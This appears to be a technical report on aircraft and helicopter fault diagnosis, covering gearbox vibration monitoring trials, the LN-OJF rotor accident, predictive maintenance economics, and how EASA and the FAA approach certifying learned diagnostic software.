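The crew had shut down engine 2 early on, so they needed less help identifying the cause than working out what still worked. To calculate whether the runway was long enough, they had to account for the loss of the wing's leading-edge slats and one thrust reverser, and for weakened brakes and spoilers. A maintenance computer might reasonably suppress messages about these faults as knock-on effects, but a program for pilots would have to keep them.

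A diagnosis of the remaining effects could have been more useful. After the aircraft stopped, the crew switched off engine 1, but the fire commander told them it was still running. The fragments had cut the wiring for every means of shutting it down. Firefighters stopped it with foam about three hours after landing. If the crew had known this in the air, they could have warned the emergency services and planned how to get passengers off an aircraft with a running engine and leaking fuel.

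Such a program would also have had to handle incorrect data. When the fragments damaged the cables from the generator on engine 2, a switch opened to protect the rest of the electrical system. Airbus found that the monitoring system had registered the open switch as closed, which prevented the aircraft from restoring power to part of the network. Airbus planned a software change to detect the switch's position reliably.

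Rolls-Royce responded to the accident with a new diagnostic rule in the engine's control software. The disc had burst because an oil fire separated it from its shaft, which let it spin too fast. The new software first checks for a rapid temperature change in the air that cools the turbine, a sign of fire. If the compressor then slows unusually quickly, the software diagnoses a broken shaft or loose disc, cuts off the fuel at once and alerts the crew. Rolls-Royce reported that the whole fleet of these engines had the software by 6 December, 32 days after the accident.

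### Learned diagnosis on current airliners

Engineers wrote both the Rolls-Royce rule and the 777's fault model by hand. It is unclear whether any airliner now in service has an approved onboard diagnostic function trained on data. Felke's account does not describe one, but it dates from 2009 and covers only the 777 and 787.

The answer may also depend on what counts as learned. Felke explained that engineers can fill a table of faults and symptoms from design data and simulations or from service records. If they use records of real faults, that data would determine how the onboard computer ranks causes, but the computer would only look up fixed numbers. Airlines can also apply learned methods off the aircraft, to data from completed flights.

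### Faults that nobody noticed

A fault enters the service records only if it triggers a message, causes a visible problem or turns up in an inspection. The records therefore cannot show what share of all faults the onboard software detects. An aircraft type with few fault messages may be very reliable, or its software may be missing faults.

The Qantas engine had such a hidden defect. Its oil fire began at a crack in a pipe whose wall was too thin because of a manufacturing error, and the crack had been growing for some time before the accident flight. Rolls-Royce then examined the pipes and manufacturing records of other engines of that type and removed 40 engines from service. Most had pipes with thin walls, and the company withdrew the oldest design because its manufacturing records were missing. A thin wall does not change an engine's temperature or oil pressure until the pipe leaks,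 so a monitor that relied on those readings could not have found these engines.

Airlines can estimate how many faults their software misses by inspecting equipment whether or not it has triggered a message. Suppose workshops find 50 worn bearings during routine overhauls, and the software had reported 30 of them beforehand. The software would have detected about 60% of the bearings worn enough for an inspector to notice.

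## Learned monitoring of downloaded data from helicopters and airlines

Airlines and helicopter operators can use a learned fault detector without installing it on an aircraft. The aircraft records data in flight, and a computer on the ground analyses them after landing. The computer can be as powerful as the task requires and can compare each aircraft with the rest of the fleet. Engineers can also retrain the detector without changing any equipment on the aircraft. Most importantly, an analyst can check an alert before anyone acts on it, so a false alert takes up only some of the analyst's time.

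Helicopter gearbox monitoring is the best-documented example. The main gearbox connects the engines to the rotor, and on some helicopters the failure of a single gear can make the rotor come off. In the early 1990s, North Sea operators began installing health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record gearbox vibration. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later funded research into smarter analysis because of concerns that people could not examine so much data thoroughly.

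### How vibration becomes a condition indicator

Accelerometers on the gearbox casing pick up vibration from many gears, shafts and bearings at once, so the software has to separate the sources. Two meshing gears vibrate at a frequency equal to the number of teeth on one gear multiplied by its rotation speed. A 20-tooth gear turning 50 times a second produces a tone at 1,000 hertz, and a slightly unbalanced shaft turning with it adds another at 50 hertz. The software cuts the recording into segments, each lasting one turn of the shaft, and averages them. Vibration that repeats on every turn remains, while most of the rest cancels out.

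The software then reduces the signal to a few numbers called condition indicators. One gives the strength of the once-per-turn vibration, which rises if a shaft is out of balance. Others give the strength of the meshing tone, the overall level of vibration, and how much of the signal consists of sharp knocks like those a damaged gear tooth might produce.

A basic HUMS compares each indicator with a threshold. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes how this method failed in 2002, when a large crack grew in a gear inside a Super Puma's main gearbox. Several indicators changed, but the HUMS raised no alert. Similar changes were common in healthy gearboxes. Only one indicator was high compared with more than 100 others in the fleet, and it had been high before the crack appeared. Mechanics found the crack only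 because a second crack happened to release a piece of metal, which set off a detector in the oil system.

### Training on a fleet with unknown faults

The CAA commissioned GE Aviation to develop a better method with Bristow Helicopters, which flew 15 Super Pumas of the AS332L type from Aberdeen, Scatsta and Den Helder when the work began in 2004. Gearbox faults were too rare to train a classifier, so GE Aviation built an anomaly detector. It describes the usual combinations of condition indicators as a sum of bell-shaped distributions:

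p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x)

Here x is the set of indicators from one recording, each N is a bell-shaped distribution centred on a common combination of values, and the weights w add up to 1. A low value of p means that few recordings in the training data resemble this one. The detector converts p into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The first version required three of the last four recordings to pass the threshold.

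Combining indicators can expose a fault that no single indicator shows. Suppose two indicators usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and a single bell-shaped distribution describes them both. A recording in which both are two standard deviations above average is fairly ordinary. If the first is two above and the second two below, the probability density p is about 50 million times lower, even though each indicator is still two standard deviations from its average.

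Each gearbox also vibrates in its own way, so a value that is normal for one may be a warning sign in another. GE Aviation therefore trained separate models for absolute values and for trends. The trend models subtract the median of a gearbox's past readings from each new reading.

The training data came from helicopters in service and included unidentified faults and sensor problems. To limit their influence, the program fitted more distributions than it needed, then removed those that poorly represented the fleet as a whole. Engineers controlled how much it removed by estimating the share of bad data. They would normally have chosen 1% or 2%, but used 8% because sensor problems were so common. Removing too little could lead the detector to treat a widespread fault as normal, while removing too much could make it flag healthy gearboxes.

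When GE Aviation ran the detector on the 2002 recordings, it flagged the cracked gear about 40 hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. This was a useful check, but the developers knew about the case while designing the detector because it had prompted the project.

### The trial on Bristow's Super Pumas

Bristow first used the detector for six months in 2006. Every night, Bristow's computers sent new HUMS data from Aberdeen to a GE Aviation server in Southampton, and its staff viewed the results on a website. A second trial ran for almost all of 2008, after GE Aviation had rebuilt the models. This time GE Aviation's analysts reviewed the alerts and sent Bristow a daily report on which ones to investigate.

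In the first trial, the fleet flew 9,951 hours, and the learned detector raised 1,484 alerts while the existing HUMS raised 1,381. In the second, the fleet flew 11,096 hours, and the learned detector raised 1,509 alerts while the HUMS raised 1,749. The learned detector raised about one alert every seven flying hours in both trials. A stricter threshold, which GE Aviation had chosen for a project on military Chinooks, would have cut the detector's 2008 total to 587 alerts, reducing the daily average from about four to fewer than two.

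These totals do not give a false alarm rate, because one lasting problem could trigger many alerts. In the first trial, a few aircraft produced most of the alerts in most of the analyses. GE Aviation instead described 15 example cases from each period. The second set includes three cases from 2007, between the trials, when Bristow kept using the detector.

| Outcome | 2006 trial | 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
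| Learned detector found a fault that the HUMS missed | 6 | 1 |
| Both found the fault | 4 | 9 |
| HUMS found a fault that the learned detector missed | 1 | 0 |
| HUMS alert was false or premature | 1 | 1 |
| Learned detector's alert was false or premature | 2 | 1 |
| Cause remained unknown | 2 | 4 |

One case appears in two rows of each column, so each column adds up to 16. The UK Civil Aviation Authority paper presents the cases as a selection, so they can't be used to calculate precision or the share of faults detected. Five of the six faults that only the learned detector found in 2006 were in the monitoring equipment, such as sensors and wiring. In one of these cases, a data processing unit caused many alerts. When mechanics moved the unit to another helicopter, the alerts moved with it, which confirmed the diagnosis.

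The detector missed only one fault, damage to bearings in a tail rotor. The HUMS flagged increased once-per-turn vibration, but the learned detector combined that indicator with seven others and raised no alert. Similar damage had occurred on other helicopters after a change of grease, so the training data may have included the same problem. GE Aviation added a model that used only the shaft vibration indicators, and it flagged the damage when the researchers ran it on the old recordings.

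Faults inside gearboxes were much harder to confirm. In one case, the learned detector flagged an accessory gearbox continuously from March 2007 while the HUMS raised no alerts. Bristow replaced the gearbox a year later and the readings returned to normal. It asked the manufacturer what the workshop had found inside, but had received no answer by the end of the trial. Bristow could not obtain a workshop report on any part it removed for unusual vibration or metal in the oil during either trial.

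A return to normal readings after a gearbox is replaced is weak evidence that the old one was damaged. Each gearbox has its own pattern of vibration, so replacing a healthy but unusual one could have the same effect. Vibration can also change for unknown reasons, as in one gearbox where a meshing tone began abnormally low and rose to a normal level over about a month.

The CAA considered the detector effective and practical, and expected such systems to raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level. The trial partly supports that judgement, since the detector often showed unusual vibration earlier and more clearly than the HUMS, and with the stricter threshold it would still have flagged 14 of the 15 cases in the second set. But without inspections of the removed gearboxes, nobody could tell what share of serious faults it would catch.

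### The loss of LN-OJF

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off an EC 225 Super Puma (LN-OJF) cruising at 2,000 feet, killing all 13 people aboard. The helicopter was carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the main gearbox's planet gears. These gears roll around a central gear inside a fixed outer ring. The inner surface of each planet gear is also the part of its bearing that the rollers run along.

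The crack began at a microscopic pit on that surface, grew beneath it, turned towards the teeth and broke through the rim. It shed only a little metal, although designers had expected a damaged bearing to shed many flakes before the gear broke. The gearbox had no second path for the load, so one broken planet gear was enough to destroy it.

LN-OJF had 25 accelerometers, eight of them on the main gearbox. After each flight, a ground computer calculated the condition indicators, and engineers checked whether any had crossed a threshold. The operator, CHC, reviewed the data daily, and the manufacturer, Airbus Helicopters, also received them. After the accident, Airbus Helicopters examined more than 150 flying hours of vibration data and found no clear trend or abnormal behaviour. The gearbox had vibrated less than the fleet average. Data from the last flight were missing because the system had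 not finished processing them.

The Accident Investigation Board Norway explained that planet bearings are difficult to monitor from outside the gearbox because a damaged bearing produces weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance, and the meshing gears are usually louder. The bearings also move around inside the gearbox, and on the EC 225 a single accelerometer covered both sets of planet gears. Averaging the signal over turns of a shaft does not help, because a bearing's vibration does not repeat in step with the shaft.

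The accident did not directly test a learned detector like Bristow's, because the ground computer compared indicators with thresholds. A learned detector might find an unusual combination of indicators that each look normal, but it cannot detect a fault whose vibration does not reach the accelerometer clearly enough to change the indicators. The Bristow trial had not tested this ability either, since its 35 analyses included the planet gears but none was specific to their bearings.

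Airbus Helicopters relied mainly on magnetic plugs in the oil system to warn of damage to planet bearings. Mechanics inspected the plugs six times after installing the gearbox in January 2016, the last time about 15 flying hours before the accident, and found no metal. The mechanics would have had to remove the gearbox after collecting 50 square millimetres of flakes or a single flake larger than 2 square millimetres.

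Investigators found that three damaged areas on the broken gear had shed about 28 square millimetres in total. Airbus Helicopters later found in a test that the plugs caught only 12% of the debris. At that rate, they would have caught about 3.4 square millimetres from this gear, and the gear would have had to shed about 420 square millimetres before mechanics collected 50. One large flake could have triggered a removal sooner, but only if it had reached a plug, and the oil cooler trapped some of the largest pieces.

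The helicopter's memory card kept recording as the gearbox broke up. The first sign was a change in engine torque, followed 0.25 seconds later by a warning of low oil pressure and 2 seconds after that by a warning of metal in the oil. The indicated rotor speed was zero within 4 seconds of the first sign. Both warnings were correct but came far too late for the crew to land.

### Better sensors and faster analysis

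After the accident, the Norwegian investigators recommended further research into detecting damage to planet bearings. One option is to put a sensor closer to the bearings. AIN's *Gearbox Sensor Detects Failures Earlier* (2015) describes a Cranfield University project that placed a sensor inside a helicopter gearbox and sent its signal to a receiver outside. *Vibration Health or Alternative Monitoring Technologies* describes a laboratory test with a single planet gear, in which sensors close to the bearing detected damage to its outer surface. Acoustic emission sensors, which pick up high-frequency waves released by cracking or rubbing metal, did better than vibration sensors.

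The Accident Investigation Board Norway agreed that Cranfield's research had shown that internal sensors were feasible, but noted that it used limited data and equipment unsuitable for service. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, when Jung, Blunt and colleagues presented work on a sensor for use inside helicopter gearboxes (*An improved wireless vibration sensor*).

Faster analysis could help with faults that develop within a day. Operators usually collected HUMS data at the end of the day's flying, but Aviation Week's *CHC Tests Automated Real-Time Helicopter HUMS* reports that CHC has tested automatic analysis in real time. Matthew Greaves, who led Cranfield's safety and accident investigation centre, told AIN that HUMS was designed to give 50 hours' notice of a failure, but that it now needed to be able to detect one just a few hours ahead. An alert that late would be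 little use if no analyst read it until the next morning. But real-time analysis would bring back some of the difficulties of onboard diagnosis, because the crew might have to act before anyone could check the alert.

### Airline platforms in 2026

Airlines use downloaded data for predictive maintenance. Software estimates which parts are likely to fail soon so that mechanics can replace them at a convenient time. Aircraft manufacturers can offer this as a service because they can combine data from many airlines.

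Comoglio reported in *TransNusa Adopts Airbus Skywise Core X2 And Fleet Performance+* (2026) that TransNusa had become the first Indonesian airline to adopt the two Airbus products for predictive maintenance. Boeing introduced a competing platform, Dataliner, on 20 October 2026. Boeing built Dataliner with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a service for developing AI applications (Comoglio, *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform With Microsoft*, 2026).

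These announcements show that manufacturers are selling such platforms and that airlines are adopting them, but not that the predictions are accurate. To judge accuracy, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the platform raised, how many of the removed parts were damaged, and how many parts failed without an alert. The figures should cover every alert in a set period, because a company could otherwise publicise only the successful cases.

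Lin and colleagues' study of bleed air faults gives a better idea of what is possible because it used data from real airline flights and maintenance records. Its best classifier averaged 60% precision, but that result does not apply to Airbus's or Boeing's products.

### Deciding whether to act on an alert

Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports that maintenance firms are responding to false alerts by adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. The right balance depends on the consequences of acting on a false alert and of ignoring a true one.

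Suppose replacing a valve costs $5,000 if done overnight, but $50,000 if done after it fails and delays a flight. Replacing the valve after every alert costs $5,000 each time. Ignoring the alerts costs an average of $50,000 per alert multiplied by the share of alerts that are true. Acting on alerts is therefore cheaper if more than 10% of them are true, so an airline could sensibly use a system whose alerts are mostly false.

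A cheap inspection can make less precise alerts worthwhile. If a $500 inspection reliably shows whether the valve is failing, the airline saves $44,500 on each true alert and loses $500 on each false one. It comes out ahead as long as more than about 1.1% of alerts are true.

This arithmetic leaves out how mechanics respond to false alerts. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong after nine alerts in a row may not look carefully after the tenth. The costs may also fall on different companies. If an airline pays for delays and a maintenance firm pays for replacements under a fixed-price contract, the firm will want fewer alerts than the airline does.

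None of this applies directly to a part like LN-OJF's planet gear, whose failure could kill everyone aboard. When such a part is suspect, the operator has to inspect it, replace it or stop flying, even if most alerts have been false.

### Language models and maintenance records

A mechanic who receives an alert still has to work out what to do about it. The answer may be in a manual of thousands of pages, or in a note that another mechanic wrote years earlier. With a language model, the mechanic can ask a question in ordinary words. A search program finds relevant passages in the manuals and repair records, and the language model then writes an answer based on them, ideally with a link to each passage so that the mechanic can check it.

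The search may miss the right passage or find one for a different version of the aircraft. The model may leave out a step or add one that is not in the manual. Another weakness is that repair records list what mechanics replaced, which may not have been what was broken.

In the Cessna simulation study by Wei, Hu and colleagues, a language model made more unsupported statements than a fixed template did. But the study tested written explanations of simulated faults, so it provides little evidence about how well a model would search real manuals or whether it would help a mechanic find a fault sooner.

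A more useful test would start with past faults that did not return after a repair. Researchers would give the model the symptoms, hide the repair, and check whether its first few suggestions included the part that fixed the fault. They would have to remove every other record of the same fault on the same aircraft, or the model could find the answer there. They should also compare it with an ordinary keyword search, which is cheaper and cannot invent a procedure.

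### Parts removed before they fail

Predictive maintenance is difficult to evaluate because acting on a correct alert prevents the failure that would have confirmed it. If mechanics replace a valve after an alert and no failure follows, the alert may have prevented one or the old valve may have been healthy.

An airline cannot tell from before-and-after failure counts alone how many failures a predictive system prevented. Suppose an airline had 40 valve failures in the year before it bought such a system. The next year, it replaces 100 valves because of alerts and has only 10 failures. If it would otherwise have had 40 failures again, the system prevented 30, and 70 of the replacements were unnecessary that year. But if the manufacturer had also introduced a more durable valve that would have reduced failures to 15 by itself, the same figures would mean that the system prevented only five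 failures and that 95 replacements were unnecessary.

An airline can separate these effects by introducing the system on half its fleet first and comparing the two halves over the same period. For parts whose failure causes only a delay, the airline can also run the system without showing the alerts to mechanics, then count how many of the flagged parts fail.

Early removal also affects the training data. A valve that mechanics replace after an alert has no failure date. If the airline records it as a failure anyway, the next version of the system will learn to repeat the earlier version's mistakes.

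For parts that must never fail in flight, the best evidence comes from dismantling removed parts or running them to failure on a test rig. In 2009, before the loss of LN-OJF, another Super Puma lost its rotor off Scotland after a fatigue fracture in the same type of planet gear. Few of these gears reached their intended service life, because workshops rejected them for dents, corrosion or pitting. As far as the Accident Investigation Board Norway could establish, Airbus Helicopters did not cut open any of the rejected gears between the two accidents, so it remains uncertain whether any of them had similar cracks beneath the surface.

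## What regulators now ask of learned and rule-based diagnosis

A US airline does not need FAA authorisation to use software that flags extra faults in downloaded data, as long as the software does not affect whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Replacing a required inspection with the software requires authorisation. Installing a learned detector on an aircraft is harder. The European rules for such software were still proposals in September 2026, and the FAA has been agreeing on the necessary evidence separately for each project.

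### Where the existing standards stop working

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021, according to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at aerospace companies, reports that the committee concluded that traditional development methods alone do not give adequate confidence in machine learning.

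The main problem is DO-178's traceability requirement, because a learned model's behaviour comes from its training data. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that engineers cannot derive the thousands of numbers in a learned engine monitor from its requirements. They can still write requirements for the monitor as a whole and check in the usual way that its code does arithmetic correctly.

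Two other standard checks, test coverage and failure mode and effects analysis, lose much of their value. Every neuron in a network takes part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. For failure analysis, the FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify how a learned model could malfunction.

### EASA's answer, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on.

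Developers first define the conditions in which the system must work. For an engine monitor, these might include altitude, air temperature, throttle changes, engine version and wear. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot show which requirement produced an output, but they can show that the monitor was operating in conditions they had tested. Under EASA's approach, the developers of NASA's F/A-18 monitor would have had to include inverted flight in these conditions or explicitly exclude it.

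The next step is to control the data, including its collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness, according to a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Developers must also record which data and training run produced each version of the model. Labels would be a particular problem for fault detection. In the public Cessna data, "faulty" means only that a flight took place shortly before a repair, and a developer would struggle to defend that label as correct.

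Developers then test the model on independent data and put a limit on how much worse it could perform in service. Suppose a detector misclassifies 20 of 1,000 test flights. If the flights are independent and typical of service, the true error rate is below about 2.9% with 95% confidence. But if the flights came from ten aircraft and all 20 errors were on one of them, the developers have found one troublesome aircraft in ten, and such aircraft could make up as much as 39% of the fleet. More flights by the same ten aircraft would barely reduce that figure.

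Developers must also show that the model is robust, so that it still behaves acceptably despite sensor noise and unusual conditions. They then check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. Guzman and colleagues' network, for example, became slightly less accurate on a chip, so a developer seeking approval would have to show that the chip version still met its requirements.

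EASA also wants suitable explanations for engineers and users. An anomaly score of 0.8, for example, does not show a pilot which reading to check. Once the system is in service, the operator has to watch for declining performance and changes in the data. A redesigned turbine that runs a few degrees cooler could shift every residual even when there is no fault.

EASA has supported research into how developers can meet these objectives, including MLEAP, a two-year project that studied how to measure whether data are representative and whether models generalise and are robust. EASA published the project's final report.

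### Proving properties of a bearing-life estimator

Rushby had proposed mathematical proofs for expert systems. Similar formal methods can prove that a learned model has a given property for every input in a range. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the agency's partnership with Collins Aerospace, an equipment manufacturer, to study these methods for machine learning. Cofer (2023), of Collins, presented the industrial example, a neural network that estimated the remaining useful life of a bearing.

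The researchers examined three properties. Stability means a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the defined operating conditions, and Cofer compares this to testing ordinary software with abnormal inputs. Monotonicity here means the estimated life should not rise when the signs of damage increase.

A toy estimator with a single vibration reading, v, shows how such a proof works:

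hours left = 100 − 30 × max(0, v − 1) + 10 × max(0, v − 2)

At v = 2, the estimate is 70 hours. Suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1, so v lies between 1.9 and 2.1. The first max term then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which subtracts 27 to 33 hours. The second lies between 0 and 0.1, which adds 0 to 1 hour. The estimate must therefore lie between 67 and 74 hours, which proves that none of the infinitely many possible readings in this range can change it by more than four hours.

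Monotonicity is also easy to prove here, because the estimate never rises as v increases. It is constant when v is below 1, falls by 30 hours per unit between 1 and 2, and falls by 20 hours per unit above 2.

The quick calculation is cautious because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. The estimate stays between 68 and 73 hours, so it never changes by more than three hours, but this method could not prove that. A more exact method considers the possible combinations of zero and positive max terms. Two terms give at most four combinations, while 30 could give more than a billion. Practical tools avoid checking most of them, but large networks remain difficult. The project also assessed how well the methods scale.

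The project proposed formal methods as a way to meet some of EASA's objectives, but it was a research partnership, not an application to approve the estimator. Proving that an estimator is stable and monotonic also does not show that its estimates are right. The gearbox on LN-OJF, the helicopter lost off Norway in 2016, had vibrated less than the fleet average, so a stable, monotonic estimator that relied on vibration could still have predicted a long life for it.

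### How much authority the software has

EASA classifies applications by how much the software does without a person. The examples below apply its definitions to diagnosis.

| Level | EASA's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded vibration data for later research |
| 1 | Helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide | A display that suggests a likely fault to a pilot or mechanic |
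| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Software that reduces thrust while the pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Software that shuts down an engine before a pilot could react |

Developers assess the severity of a failure separately from the level, because a higher level does not always mean greater danger. A Level 1 display that leads a pilot to shut down the wrong engine could do more harm than Level 2 software that adjusts a cabin fan. The severity determines how thorough the evidence must be.

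According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below the two highest assurance levels, which generally apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will also accept only supervised learning done before the system enters service. This second limit could allow a detector that predicts exhaust temperature from other readings but exclude one that does the same job by grouping healthy recordings by similarity. The first is supervised because each of its training examples includes the measured temperature as the right answer, while the second trains on recordings without such answers.

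### Which documents are in force

EASA's work is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and which EASA must take into account in aviation rules. EASA describes its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers systems that learn from data, at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

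EASA also publishes concept papers, which show developers what it expects before binding rules exist. The latest draft, released in June (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 to the earlier guidance.

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 as early guidance | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed 10 November 2025 | Learned systems at Levels 1 and 2 |
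| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Rules for particular areas of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Still in development in June 2026 | Industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems and equipment |
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 as a plan | Safety of AI in aircraft |
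| FAA circular on health monitoring | Issued July 2022, updated December 2025; voluntary guidance | Use of monitoring in maintenance decisions |

The joint committee intends ED-324/ARP6983 to close the gap it identified in 2021. An earlier EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025 as the standard's target date, and the committee's August 2025 presentation gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target date for the committee's supporting information for the standard.

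### Would Draphys count as artificial intelligence?

NPA 2025-07 would not cover Draphys, NASA's 1980s diagnostic program, because Draphys did not learn from data. The 2026 concept paper might cover it, because the paper includes symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA's slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, give "knowledge representation and reasoning system" as an example of symbolic AI. In Issue 02, EASA noted that some applicants were moving back towards knowledge-based AI because of aviation's safety standards.

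The draft treats only some rule-based programs as AI. mefby explains that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from a separate store of knowledge, from traditional programs, in which people write every rule into traceable code.

By that distinction, the part of Draphys that reasoned about components would probably count as symbolic AI, because it searched a map of the aircraft for explanations that nobody had written in advance. Draphys's rules for known faults are harder to classify. Engineers could write them as ordinary code, but a general inference engine that chose and combined them might qualify as AI.

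The Boeing 777's maintenance computer would probably count as ordinary software, although it also depends on a model of connected components. A program on the ground worked out how failures spread, and the onboard computer looks up the stored results. Engineers could do the same with a simplified Draphys. With ten readings, each normal or abnormal, they could run it on all 1,024 combinations, check the answers and store them in a table. This would leave out the order of the symptoms, but the aircraft would carry only the table and the code to read it.

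If a program counts as symbolic AI, its developers would have to show that its knowledge is correct and complete. Draphys's map would have failed this check because it lacked the link that would have explained the hydraulic damage on the L-1011. Rushby raised similar concerns in 1988, but EASA's draft does not require developers to list every possible behaviour. According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can check them all and instead wants developers to limit the remaining uncertainty.

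### The FAA's case-by-case approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA started with general guidance, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Under the FAA roadmap, developers use existing rules where possible and start with functions whose failure would have minor effects. The FAA records any special requirements for a project in an issue paper, then uses experience from these projects to write broader guidance.

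The roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. Developers can test a fixed model, and each new version of it, before approval. They would need a way to check a changing model during use, and the FAA considers this a lower priority that needs more research.

In 2024 the FAA thought that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It planned to publish papers in early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning, but gave no date for formal advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

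In one project, Collins developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Its assurance level is D, the lowest at which a failure can still affect safety, because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the agency's rules.

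The agreement is a useful precedent, but a diagnostic program would be harder to approve. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare the two on any number of inputs. A diagnostic program rarely has such a reference, and finding the right answer may mean dismantling an engine. The first European approvals may not involve diagnosis. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to be for runway overrun warnings and then the detection of other aircraft.

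### When monitoring replaces an inspection

The FAA's 2022 circular *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* covers maintenance credit, which allows an airline to rely on monitoring alone to decide that a system is safe, or to change the timing or content of an inspection. For example, a mechanic might accept the aircraft's own tyre pressure reading instead of using a gauge. The circular contains no special provisions for machine learning.

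The airline first needs a monitoring system whose design the FAA has approved for this purpose. The company holding that approval specifies the intended use, how often the system takes readings, how to analyse them and how much data may be missing. The airline must then train its staff, identify the aircraft involved and explain how it will use the results. It must notify the FAA at least 90 days before it starts.

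If data are missing, mechanics may have to return to the ordinary inspection. Computers on the ground must be as accurate and reliable as the rest of the system, even if they are standard office equipment. Monitoring also cannot replace the inspections airlines must make of maintenance work that could endanger the aircraft if done wrong.

The circular recommends that operators without a formal programme for analysing maintenance problems tell the FAA and the manufacturer about faults that mechanics found but the system should have detected, and about alerts that a workshop test did not confirm. Such records could have helped in Bristow's helicopter trial, which lacked workshop reports on suspect parts.

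Neither the circular nor the related industry process sets a general standard for accuracy. SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* expressly leaves open the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator have to answer it for each system.

EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that approved organisations use, such as an airline's maintenance software. According to EASA, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the developer should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

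Checking every alert is not always enough to meet that condition. Suppose mechanics inspect an engine whenever a detector raises an alert but skip a routine inspection when it does not. Safety then depends on the detector being right when it raises no alert, and nobody checks those cases.

### One detector used in three ways

Suppose a detector predicts an engine's exhaust temperature and oil pressure from other readings, and raises one false alarm per 1,000 engine hours. A twin-engine airliner would then get one false alarm every 500 flight hours.

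| Use | Who acts | EASA level | Main danger of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | Mechanic | 1 | Unnecessary work, or a missed fault if the detector replaces an inspection |
| Crew advice | Pilot | 1 | Pilot shuts down a healthy engine |
| Automatic shutdown | Software | 2 or 3 | Software shuts down one or both healthy engines |

#### Maintenance advice

A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 600 false alarms a year. The airline could decide for itself whether the true alarms justified the work of investigating the false ones. Without maintenance credit, the main evidence it would need is a record of how many alerts turned out to be real faults.

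Missed faults matter more once a detector has credit to replace inspections. Suppose routine inspections find 95% of damaged engines and the detector finds 80%. If the airline uses both and their misses are independent, only 1% of damaged engines go undetected. If the detector replaces the inspections, 20% go undetected, compared with 5% with inspections alone. The detector might partly make up for this by checking the engine on every flight and finding some damage earlier.

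To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 5% of damaged engines, its developer would need to test it on 59 representative damaged engines, and it would have to detect the damage in all of them. Few airlines would have that many examples of a serious fault.

#### Crew advice

Suppose the detector tells pilots to shut down an engine. If regulators classed a needless shutdown as a major failure, it could happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The detector would give false advice 200 times in that period, so the crew would have to reject at least 199 of those messages.

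The developer would therefore also need simulator trials showing how often crews followed false advice. The developer could ease this requirement by reducing false alarms or by displaying the abnormal readings without a recommendation.

#### Automatic shutdown

Without a pilot to reject false alarms, the detector itself would have to meet the limit of one needless shutdown per 100,000 flight hours. It currently produces false alarms at 200 times that rate.

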